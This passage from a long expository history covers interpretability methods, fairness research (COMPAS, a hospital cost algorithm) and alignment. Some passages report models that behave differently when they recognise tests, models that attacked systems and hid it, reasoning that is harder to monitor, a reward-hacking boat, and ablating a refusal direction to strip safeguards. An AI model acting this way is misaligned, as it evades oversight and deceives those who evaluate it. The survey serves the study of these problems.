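2. At the second "Priya", another head searches the earlier text for that mark and finds "Raman".
3. That head raises the score of "Raman" as the next word.

This explanation identifies causes inside the network, which is what "mechanistic" originally meant. It is still incomplete, because induction heads are only part of the causal path from input to output, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some researchers now want the whole path.

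### The people already studying language models

Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, where interpretability had mostly meant saliency maps. It was less of a departure in language processing, where researchers had been looking for grammar inside neural networks since at least 2016. The BlackboxNLP workshop, which they started in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at a main conference. Many people in machine learning probably didn't notice, because they followed computer vision much more closely. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, a leading vision conference, as cited any ACL conference.

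Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, or in machine learning at all, and joined because they worried that language models could lead to a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing, in case their findings helped companies build more powerful systems. The reading lists in popular guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a new student could easily miss everything earlier.

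When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, the older group complained that they were reinventing its tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

The word "mechanistic" became harder to pin down as the two groups met. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings, two about methods and two about people:

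| Meaning of "mechanistic" | A 2017 probe for grammar in a translation model | Induction heads | Tests that only use a model's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: explains a network by the causes inside it | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical: any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: work by people from the mechanistic community | No | Yes | Depends on who ran them |
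| Broad cultural: any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The complaint about reinvention is easier to judge tool by tool.

### Probes

A probe tests what information a model's activations contain. To find out whether a language model represents which words are nouns, a researcher can:

1. Run many sentences through the model and save the activations for each word at one layer, as a list of numbers $h$.
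2. Label each word as a noun or not.
3. Fit a small classifier to the activations, usually $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The language model itself stays the same.
4. Measure how well the classifier does on new sentences.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information about nouns, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Some early probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, which is a problem for a method meant to show what a model has learned.

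In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford proposed a way to check whether a probe's success reflects the model or the probe's own ability to memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. If a probe can do this nearly as well as it predicts real grammar, it is powerful enough to memorize, so its success with grammar is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. This check resembles the shuffled-label test for saliency maps. Anthropic compared its backdoor probe with random directions for a similar reason.

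The charge that mechanistic interpretability reinvented earlier work is justified for probes. Language processing researchers were using probes by 2016 and had published much of the criticism of them by 2019, before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

### Causal interventions

To learn whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers can change that information and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers might copy activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and check whether the model now answers "Rome".

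1. Run both prompts and save the activations. For each prompt, calculate the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Say the results are 4 and −4.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the ones it had in the Eiffel Tower run.
3. Calculate the difference in scores again. If it is now 2, the patch has restored

$$\frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=75\%$$

of the original gap.

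4. Repeat this for other components to find out where the model carries information about the city.

Removing a component of a model and measuring the effect gives better evidence than a probe does, but it can still mislead. The model may have a backup for the component, so removing the component can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. The result may also hold only for prompts similar to those tested.

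Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper about editing facts in language models. His guide to the field counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper, even though the paper uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe, however, trace the technique to two teams in 2020. One team, led by Jesse Vig, was studying gender bias, including which parts of a model lead it to predict that a nurse is a woman. Fairness research therefore helped produce one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability. Language researchers also had other causal methods, such as removing a concept from a model's activations to see whether the model's behavior changed.

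### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who studied single neurons kept running into the same difficulty. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations:

1. Save a very large number of activations $h$ from the model.
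2. Turn each $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, the strengths of possible "features", none of which can be negative.
3. Rebuild the activations as $\hat h$ by adding up the features, each of which has a direction of length 1.
4. Adjust the autoencoder to make this as small as possible:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

5. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and give the feature a name.

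The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals. The second penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three topics. Law has the direction (1, 0), chess has (0, 1) and Spanish has roughly (0.71, 0.71). The activations (2, 2) could mean law and chess with a strength of 2 each, for a total of 4, or Spanish alone with a strength of about 2.8. Both rebuild the activations equally well, so the penalty favors Spanish, which has the lower total. This is usually sensible if most texts involve few topics, but it would be wrong for an article about a lawsuit between chess players.

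In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers made the feature much stronger, the model constantly brought up the bridge and even claimed to be the bridge. This intervention is better evidence that the feature represents the bridge than a list of texts about the bridge that activate it would be.

Sparse coding also predates mechanistic interpretability. Neuroscientists used it to study vision in the 1990s, and language researchers were using it on word representations by 2018. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly added scale, along with the aim of breaking a whole model into parts that people can understand. Anthropic's first results, from 2023, led many other teams to take up the method.

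### The newer community's reply

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their focus on detailed mechanisms gave them a deeper understanding of how models behave. Work on induction heads supports this. Earlier researchers had described heads that behaved in predictable ways, but the Anthropic team explained how two of them work together. The reply is much less convincing for probes, and it doesn't excuse leaving out earlier work in either case.

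Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, want the newcomers to stay. They credit the newcomers with much of the field's recent growth, and note that students want to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders want to pay for it. Language researchers had started to use the label themselves. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and people from both groups helped organize a workshop on it at ICML in 2024. At the 2023 panel, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers still submitted little to the interpretability tracks at language conferences.

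Kowalska and Kwaśnicka doubt that the term "mechanistic interpretability" has caught on widely in universities. They searched a large academic database for the term together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications from 2024, while a search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960. But the database leaves out blogs and forums, where much of the work appears, and searching for the term misses papers that use the methods under another name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also classify mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI, which is roughly the association Olah was trying to avoid.

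By 2025 the two groups shared some authors. The contributors to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organizations and universities such as Harvard and MIT. One of them, Martin Wattenberg, had earlier helped create SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. Adebayo and colleagues had tested SmoothGrad in their sanity checks.

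### The retreat from full explanation

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers hoped to understand whole models, not just a few circuits. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that developers can only discover a jailbreak by trying it. If they could look inside a model, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

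That year Google DeepMind's interpretability team became much less hopeful. In March it reported that detectors of harmful requests built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and would measure its progress with experiments on those problems. In an interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead". By Wiblin's account, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

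In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him. The model behaved well in tests but often recognized them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used steering, which in its simplest form means recording a model's activations on texts that involve a concept, subtracting the average activations on texts that don't, and adding or removing some of the difference while the model runs. When they suppressed the concept of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more, which they could learn without a full account of the model.

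A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will help. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how people would use their theories, and they would have done worse if they had only considered ideas likely to work within ten years. That is a fair warning against dropping basic research, but it doesn't help much in choosing among basic projects, since most don't turn out like Newton's. The DeepMind team leaves room for exploration, as long as it starts in a setting that seems likely to matter later.

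Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the new standard will gradually push out research aimed at understanding models. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and the results then have to beat methods that just read what the model writes. Research will survive if it beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

The critic's example is a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy reads an activation and describes it in words. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.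 This is again an autoencoder, but with text in the middle instead of a list of features.

During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where an AI investigator must work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool also did better than the investigators they were compared with. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, tools that examined internal activations had mostly done worse than good prompting.

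The critic complains that the describing copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation. Training gives some protection, because a description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. But it rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two copies could come to use words in a way that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. The worry is much like the one about saliency maps in 2018, that people will trust an explanation because it looks sensible.

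Researchers still use older tools. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Researchers have also returned to gradients. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" averages gradients over many positions in a text to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it that October, partly by using layerwise relevance propagation. Other researchers had published that method in 2015 to explain image classifiers, the kind of research Olah had wanted to distinguish his own from.

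On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction similar to DeepMind's. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing how models think.

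One reason is that models may be writing down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have recently attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and its own account may be missing or false.

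Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Such tools already contribute to the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

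## What did fairness research contribute to alignment?

Fairness researchers had to ask early on what a model ought to do, because the two sides of the COMPAS dispute meant different things by "fair". Researchers can't settle that question with tools for looking inside a model. Alignment researchers later adopted parts of the fairness researchers' answer, along with some of their methods.

### Why COMPAS couldn't satisfy both sides

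ProPublica had compared error rates. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for black and white defendants, since similar shares of each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates followed directly from meeting Northpointe's standard in two groups that reoffend at different rates. Her proof rests on one formula:

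$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of one group reoffends and a fifth of the other does.

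| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone rated high risk (80% of them reoffend) | 375 | 150 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 75 | 30 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **15%** | **3.75%** |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in one group as in the other, even though the score is equally good for both groups on the other two measures. The ratio of false alarms to correct high-risk ratings is the same in both groups, so the group with more reoffenders gets more false alarms, and these are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

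In the Broward County data, black defendants had the higher base rate. Chouldechova considered lowering their false positive rate to the white level while keeping the PPV the same for both groups. The score would then have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders, compared with the 28% that ProPublica found. A county could instead use a different cutoff for each group and give up equal PPVs, which she thought might be preferable in some cases. But it would then be treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would consider plainly unfair.

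Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Among people with a 30% score, about 30% of each group should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

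The choice between definitions affects how long people spend in jail. Chouldechova imagined a rule that gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Under this rule, the average sentences of black and white defendants who won't reoffend differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences times the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and sentences of zero or twelve months, black defendants who won't reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. The odds of a wrong high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

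All of these calculations take the base rates as given, which may be their weakest point, because the data record new arrests rather than new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half of each group reoffended but police caught 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded rates would be 40% and 30%. The formula would still hold exactly for arrests, but its results would be misleading if read as describing crime.

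### What follows for writing an objective

If nobody chooses which definition of fairness a system should meet, the definition it meets will depend on what the training procedure optimizes. A more capable model won't remove the conflict between the definitions unless it predicts perfectly.

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy, drew a related conclusion from a different set of proofs in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). Philosophers had proved that several plausible principles for judging how good an outcome is for a whole population contradict one another. Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people therefore shouldn't maximize a single fixed objective, and should represent uncertainty about what is best.

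The parallel with reward specification is weaker than it looks, however. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) retells the case of a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to go around in circles, crashing into things and collecting points, without ever finishing the race. The designers' goal was clear and nobody would defend what the boat did, so a better reward would fix the problem. In the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, no way of specifying fairness will satisfy both sides.

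The COMPAS case also involved no system searching for a loophole, and the proof holds even for a score that nobody optimized. The proof is therefore good evidence that reasonable goals can conflict, but it doesn't show whether a powerful system will exploit a badly written goal. A study of American hospitals came closer to the problem alignment researchers had in mind.

### A measured case of a wrong target

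Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial software to decide which patients to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software predicted how much a patient would cost the following year, because costs are easy to find in insurance records and sick people usually cost more.

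The team had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get this access. Their main sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

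The algorithm accurately predicted its target, cost, for both black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Accurate predictions of cost therefore had to underestimate how sick black patients were. The software left race out of its inputs, but that made no difference to the underestimate.

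The team then trained new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what they predicted.

| Predicted outcome | Black patients among the riskiest 3% | Share of all costs due to the riskiest 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group, but was moderately worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors decided many of the borderline cases but barely corrected the software's mistakes. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The company that made the software later confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How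 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Predicting a mixture of cost and health reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, an early summary that the team presented at FAT\* in 2019, identifies "the algorithm's objective function itself" as the root cause. A later paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, calls the case "a misalignment between target and proxy". Alignment researchers had mostly illustrated this problem with games and imaginary robots. The hospital study gave them an example from a product already in use, with a count of the people it failed and a test of the remedy.

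The study differs from the boat race in that its software caused harm by doing exactly what it was built to do. It didn't discover a trick, and its predictions weren't pushed to an extreme score. Still, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that giving a model more information can make it better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting what people care about. For instance, someone's neighborhood may help predict arrests mainly because police patrol some neighborhoods more than others, so a model with that information predicts arrests better but may predict crime worse.

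The remedy depended on having something better to measure. Even a count of chronic illnesses is imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the least biased of three possible targets using only 1,024 patients. Someone still had to think of the three targets, and a goal such as "be helpful" may have no objective measure like a blood test.

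### When people game the measure

A paper at the same FAT\* conference in January 2019 brought the two fields together more directly. Moritz Hardt, who had helped start the 2014 fairness workshop, wrote it with Anca Dragan, John Miller and Smitha Milli. Dragan had co-written the 2016 paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a robot that learns what a person wants, and she later led alignment research at Google DeepMind. The four studied Goodhart's law in cases where people game the model that evaluates them.

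The usual response to gaming is to make the classifier stricter. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, asked who pays for that. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants who have at least a 50% chance of repaying. Applicants can make themselves look more reliable, say by opening extra credit lines, and each 10 points of apparent improvement costs them half of what the loan is worth to them. No one will spend more than the loan is worth, so applicants will improve their apparent chance by at most 20 points:

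1. With a cutoff of 50%, anyone whose real chance is at least 30% pays to reach it, and the lender accepts many bad risks.
2. The lender raises the cutoff to 70%. Now only people whose real chance is at least 50% find it worth paying, so the lender accepts exactly the applicants it wanted.
3. An applicant with a real chance of 55%, whom the lender wanted all along, must now spend three-quarters of the loan's value to look like a 70% applicant.

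Milli and colleagues use "social burden" to mean the average cost that people who deserve acceptance must bear to get it. They proved, for a broad class of cost functions, that this burden rises whenever a lender becomes more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming.

The burden can also fall unequally. If changing their features costs members of one group twice as much as members of another, their burden is twice as large, and every rise in the cutoff widens the gap. The gap also grows if deserving members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The paper assumes a simple cost for raising a score and doesn't measure what people spend, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. It also covers only gaming that leaves a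 person's real chance of repaying unchanged, whereas a rule that got people to pay off their debts might be worth the burden.

Alignment researchers usually want to make a reward model harder to game, and they don't need to worry about the burden this places on the language model that games it. A stricter credit score, by contrast, also burdens honest applicants. The paper is a useful caution for anyone who applies the habits of adversarial robustness research to decisions about people.

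### From debiasing words to editing activations

One technique passed from fairness research into alignment with very little change. It began with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and give similar lists to words used in similar ways. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft published *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, named after an analogy that one set of embeddings produced. They compared pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction that corresponded to gender, then removed that direction from words that shouldn't have a gender, such as "nurse".

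If $x$ is a word's list of numbers and $v$ is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, the edited word is

$$x' = x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

The product $x\cdot v$ measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see how this works. Let "nurse" be $x=(2,1)$ and the gender direction be $v=(0.6,0.8)$. Then $x\cdot v=2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, and

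$$x'=(2,1)-2\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,-0.6)$$

The edited word has no gender component left, since $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embeddings' analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much of the gender bias remained in word embeddings after editing. Words that had leaned female still clustered together, and a classifier could identify a word's original gender leaning from the edited embeddings about 89% of the time, down from 98% before editing. Gender was evidently spread over more than one direction.

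Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, answered with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. They trained a linear probe to predict gender, removed the direction it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than guessing. A year later, some of the same researchers used INLP to remove concepts such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. This was one of the causal methods that predated the mechanistic interpretability community.

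LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, replaced the repeated probing with a single calculation. It proved that linear probes can't predict a group once the average activation is the same for every group, and it found the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. Ravfogel was a coauthor, and the lead author, Nora Belrose, had also worked on the attack on KataGo, so the method passed from fairness to alignment through researchers as well as papers.

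LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose one group's activations are all 0 and the other's are half +1 and half −1. Both averages are 0, but a probe that checks the distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly. A later layer of the model might do the same.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues applied the 2016 formula to chatbots. As in steering, they compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction, then removed it throughout the model. Thirteen open-weight chat models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The finding helps explain how refusal works, but it also gave anyone with a model's weights a way to remove its safeguards with little compute. Projection is standard linear algebra, so the shared formula doesn't prove that Arditi's team borrowed from fairness research. INLP and LEACE share an author, which is much better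 evidence of borrowing.

In 2025 two interpretability researchers, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, used the technique for its original purpose, reducing bias, in language models screening job applicants. Telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when they added realistic details such as a company description. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favor of black and female applicants. Editing the race and gender directions in the models' activations usually reduced the difference to below 1%. Gonen and Goldberg's criticism is less of a worry here because Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, not just what a probe could find.

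### From "fair to whom" to "aligned with whom"

Fairness researchers already routinely asked how a system's errors affected different people. Alignment researchers usually imagined one person instructing one machine, without specifying who that person was.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, addresses that gap by separating the technical problem of getting values into a system from the normative problem of choosing them. He argues that people will keep disagreeing about morality for good reasons, so the task is to find principles they can accept as fair despite their disagreement, rather than the one true theory. By 2025, vocabulary was also moving from alignment into trustworthy machine learning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a work on checking deployed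 models, uses Gabriel's distinction between avoiding unsafe outcomes and serving the best values for society as a whole.

Gabriel and Ghazavi tied the question directly to fairness research. They describe biased systems in courts and hospitals as cases of "social value misalignment", because such systems fail to do what society wants even if they do what their owners want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise lists COMPAS and the hospital algorithm among real cases of value misalignment.

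Adding up everyone's answers doesn't solve the problem. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. People in poorer countries were more inclined to favor those of higher status, a view that can be hard to justify even if it is popular. A single user's preferences, instructions and intentions can also be misinformed or unethical. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore want AI systems to follow principles that the people affected by the systems would widely endorse. They concede that the many published lists of AI principles come mostly from experts, who may not represent those people.

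Gabriel argues that a divided society could still agree on principles for AI, because people with different beliefs can support the same principle for different reasons, as many religions and secular philosophies support human rights. This is plausible for broad principles, but the people in the COMPAS dispute all agreed that the score should be fair and still disagreed about what fairness required.

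Language models let researchers study the question with measurements. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, one of the robustness researchers Open Philanthropy had funded, and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia gave models questions from American opinion polls. The study resembled a fairness audit, but instead of comparing error rates across groups, it compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and they represented people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

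The training method is part of the reason. Suppose 70% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer blunt advice and 30% prefer gentle advice. A reward model trained on all their ratings together will score blunt advice higher, and a language model trained heavily to maximize that score will be blunt nearly every time. If the 30% mostly belong to one culture or age group, the system will fail that group almost every time, despite an overall approval rate of 70%.

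Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three alternatives in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model could present the range of reasonable answers, let each user steer it toward a particular outlook, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. In the example, the model would offer both kinds of advice, ask the user which kind they want, or be gentle 30% of the time. Each alternative has a drawback. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, a model that anyone can steer will also reflect ugly views, and patients don't want medical advice chosen at random.

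In 2025 Milli, who had worked on strategic classification, and colleagues reported a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Asking more people to choose between answers doesn't close this gap if the answers are all alike, so the team generated deliberately varied answers and released almost 200,000 comparisons between them.

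Gabriel and Geoff Keeling took the argument further that year in *A matter of principle?*, which describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They object to the goal of following a user's intentions, and to Anthropic's formula of being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behavior to everyone it affects. They want the principles to be chosen through a fair process instead, though people can also disagree about who should take part in that process and how they should decide. Work with broader aims has since cited the paper, including *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI that helps people flourish.

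The question of how to choose a system's values fairly complements most technical alignment work but can't replace it. A fairly chosen set of values won't help if developers can't reliably make a system follow any set. If they can, they still have to choose the values fairly, a problem fairness researchers had been working on for much simpler systems.

### Brian Christian's single history

The science writer Brian Christian treated fairness and alignment as one story in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The book starts with biased word embeddings, COMPAS and medical models that nobody can interpret, then turns to reinforcement learning and badly chosen rewards. It ends with machines that try to infer what people want and remain uncertain about it. In Christian's account, the failures all come from systems doing what their makers specified rather than what they meant.

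That is a fair description of the hospital algorithm and the boat race. It fits COMPAS less well, since Northpointe could say that its score did what it was meant to do. The early chapters center on defendants and job applicants, who never chose the system that judges them, while the later ones center mostly on the people giving a robot its goals. Calling both problems "alignment" helped readers see what they had in common, but it also made the conflict of interest between a defendant and the county easier to overlook.

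### What alignment left behind

Alignment researchers adopted fairness research's measurements and vocabulary much more readily than its practice of involving affected people or its legal remedies.

In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that developers should build predictive systems together with the people they are likely to affect. They describe how the statistician Kristian Lum invited people who had been subject to such decisions to speak at academic conferences, which led to a tutorial on pretrial detention at FAT\*. They also want researchers to consider whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. For instance, a more accurate model for sending out police patrols wouldn't address most objections to how police treat a neighborhood.

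The best-known counterpart in alignment is Collective Constitutional AI, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot in 2023, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and did about as well on other tests. The process resembled an opinion poll in that the participants were a cross-section of the public, not people whom a particular decision had harmed, and Anthropic had no obligation to use their rules in its products.

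Legal remedy is further from the usual concerns of alignment research. Kusner and Loftus trace part of fairness research to legal scholarship, particularly work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on how poorly existing law deals with biased algorithms. American employment law already had a concept for the problem, disparate impact, under which a hiring rule can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. Regulators use a rule of thumb that no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80% of the highest group's. If a company hires 25% of female applicants, it should hire at least 20% of male ones.

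These remedies have often been weak. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, who objected that his sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS score whose method was a trade secret. The court required only that such reports carry warnings about the score's limits. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a low priority, though people can still bring their own suits. Even so, Loomis could take his objection to court. The usual remedy in alignment research is to retrain the model, which may help future job applicants but does nothing for someone who has already lost a job because of the model.

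## How did governments and companies use and regroup these terms?

In April 2019, the European Commission's group of 52 experts published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", before the Commission had a law to require it. Such AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust, and the guidelines broke the ethical part into seven requirements.

In *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (2022), Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the group's work, traced how the phrase "trustworthy AI" spread. Officials were also using "ethical AI", "responsible AI" and "beneficial AI". The last, which the Future of Life Institute had promoted, had the closest ties to alignment research, but "trustworthy AI" caught on. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it within weeks, though its principles didn't cover everything in the European guidelines. The G20 then took the phrase from the OECD without defining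 it. Stix found no American policy document that used "trustworthy AI" before the European group's first draft, but she couldn't tell whether the Americans had borrowed it.

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which mostly match the European ones.

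| Concern | European requirement (2019) | NIST characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Attacks | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
| Distribution shift | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Accidents | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Explanations | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
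| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Responsibility for harm | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Part of "safe" |
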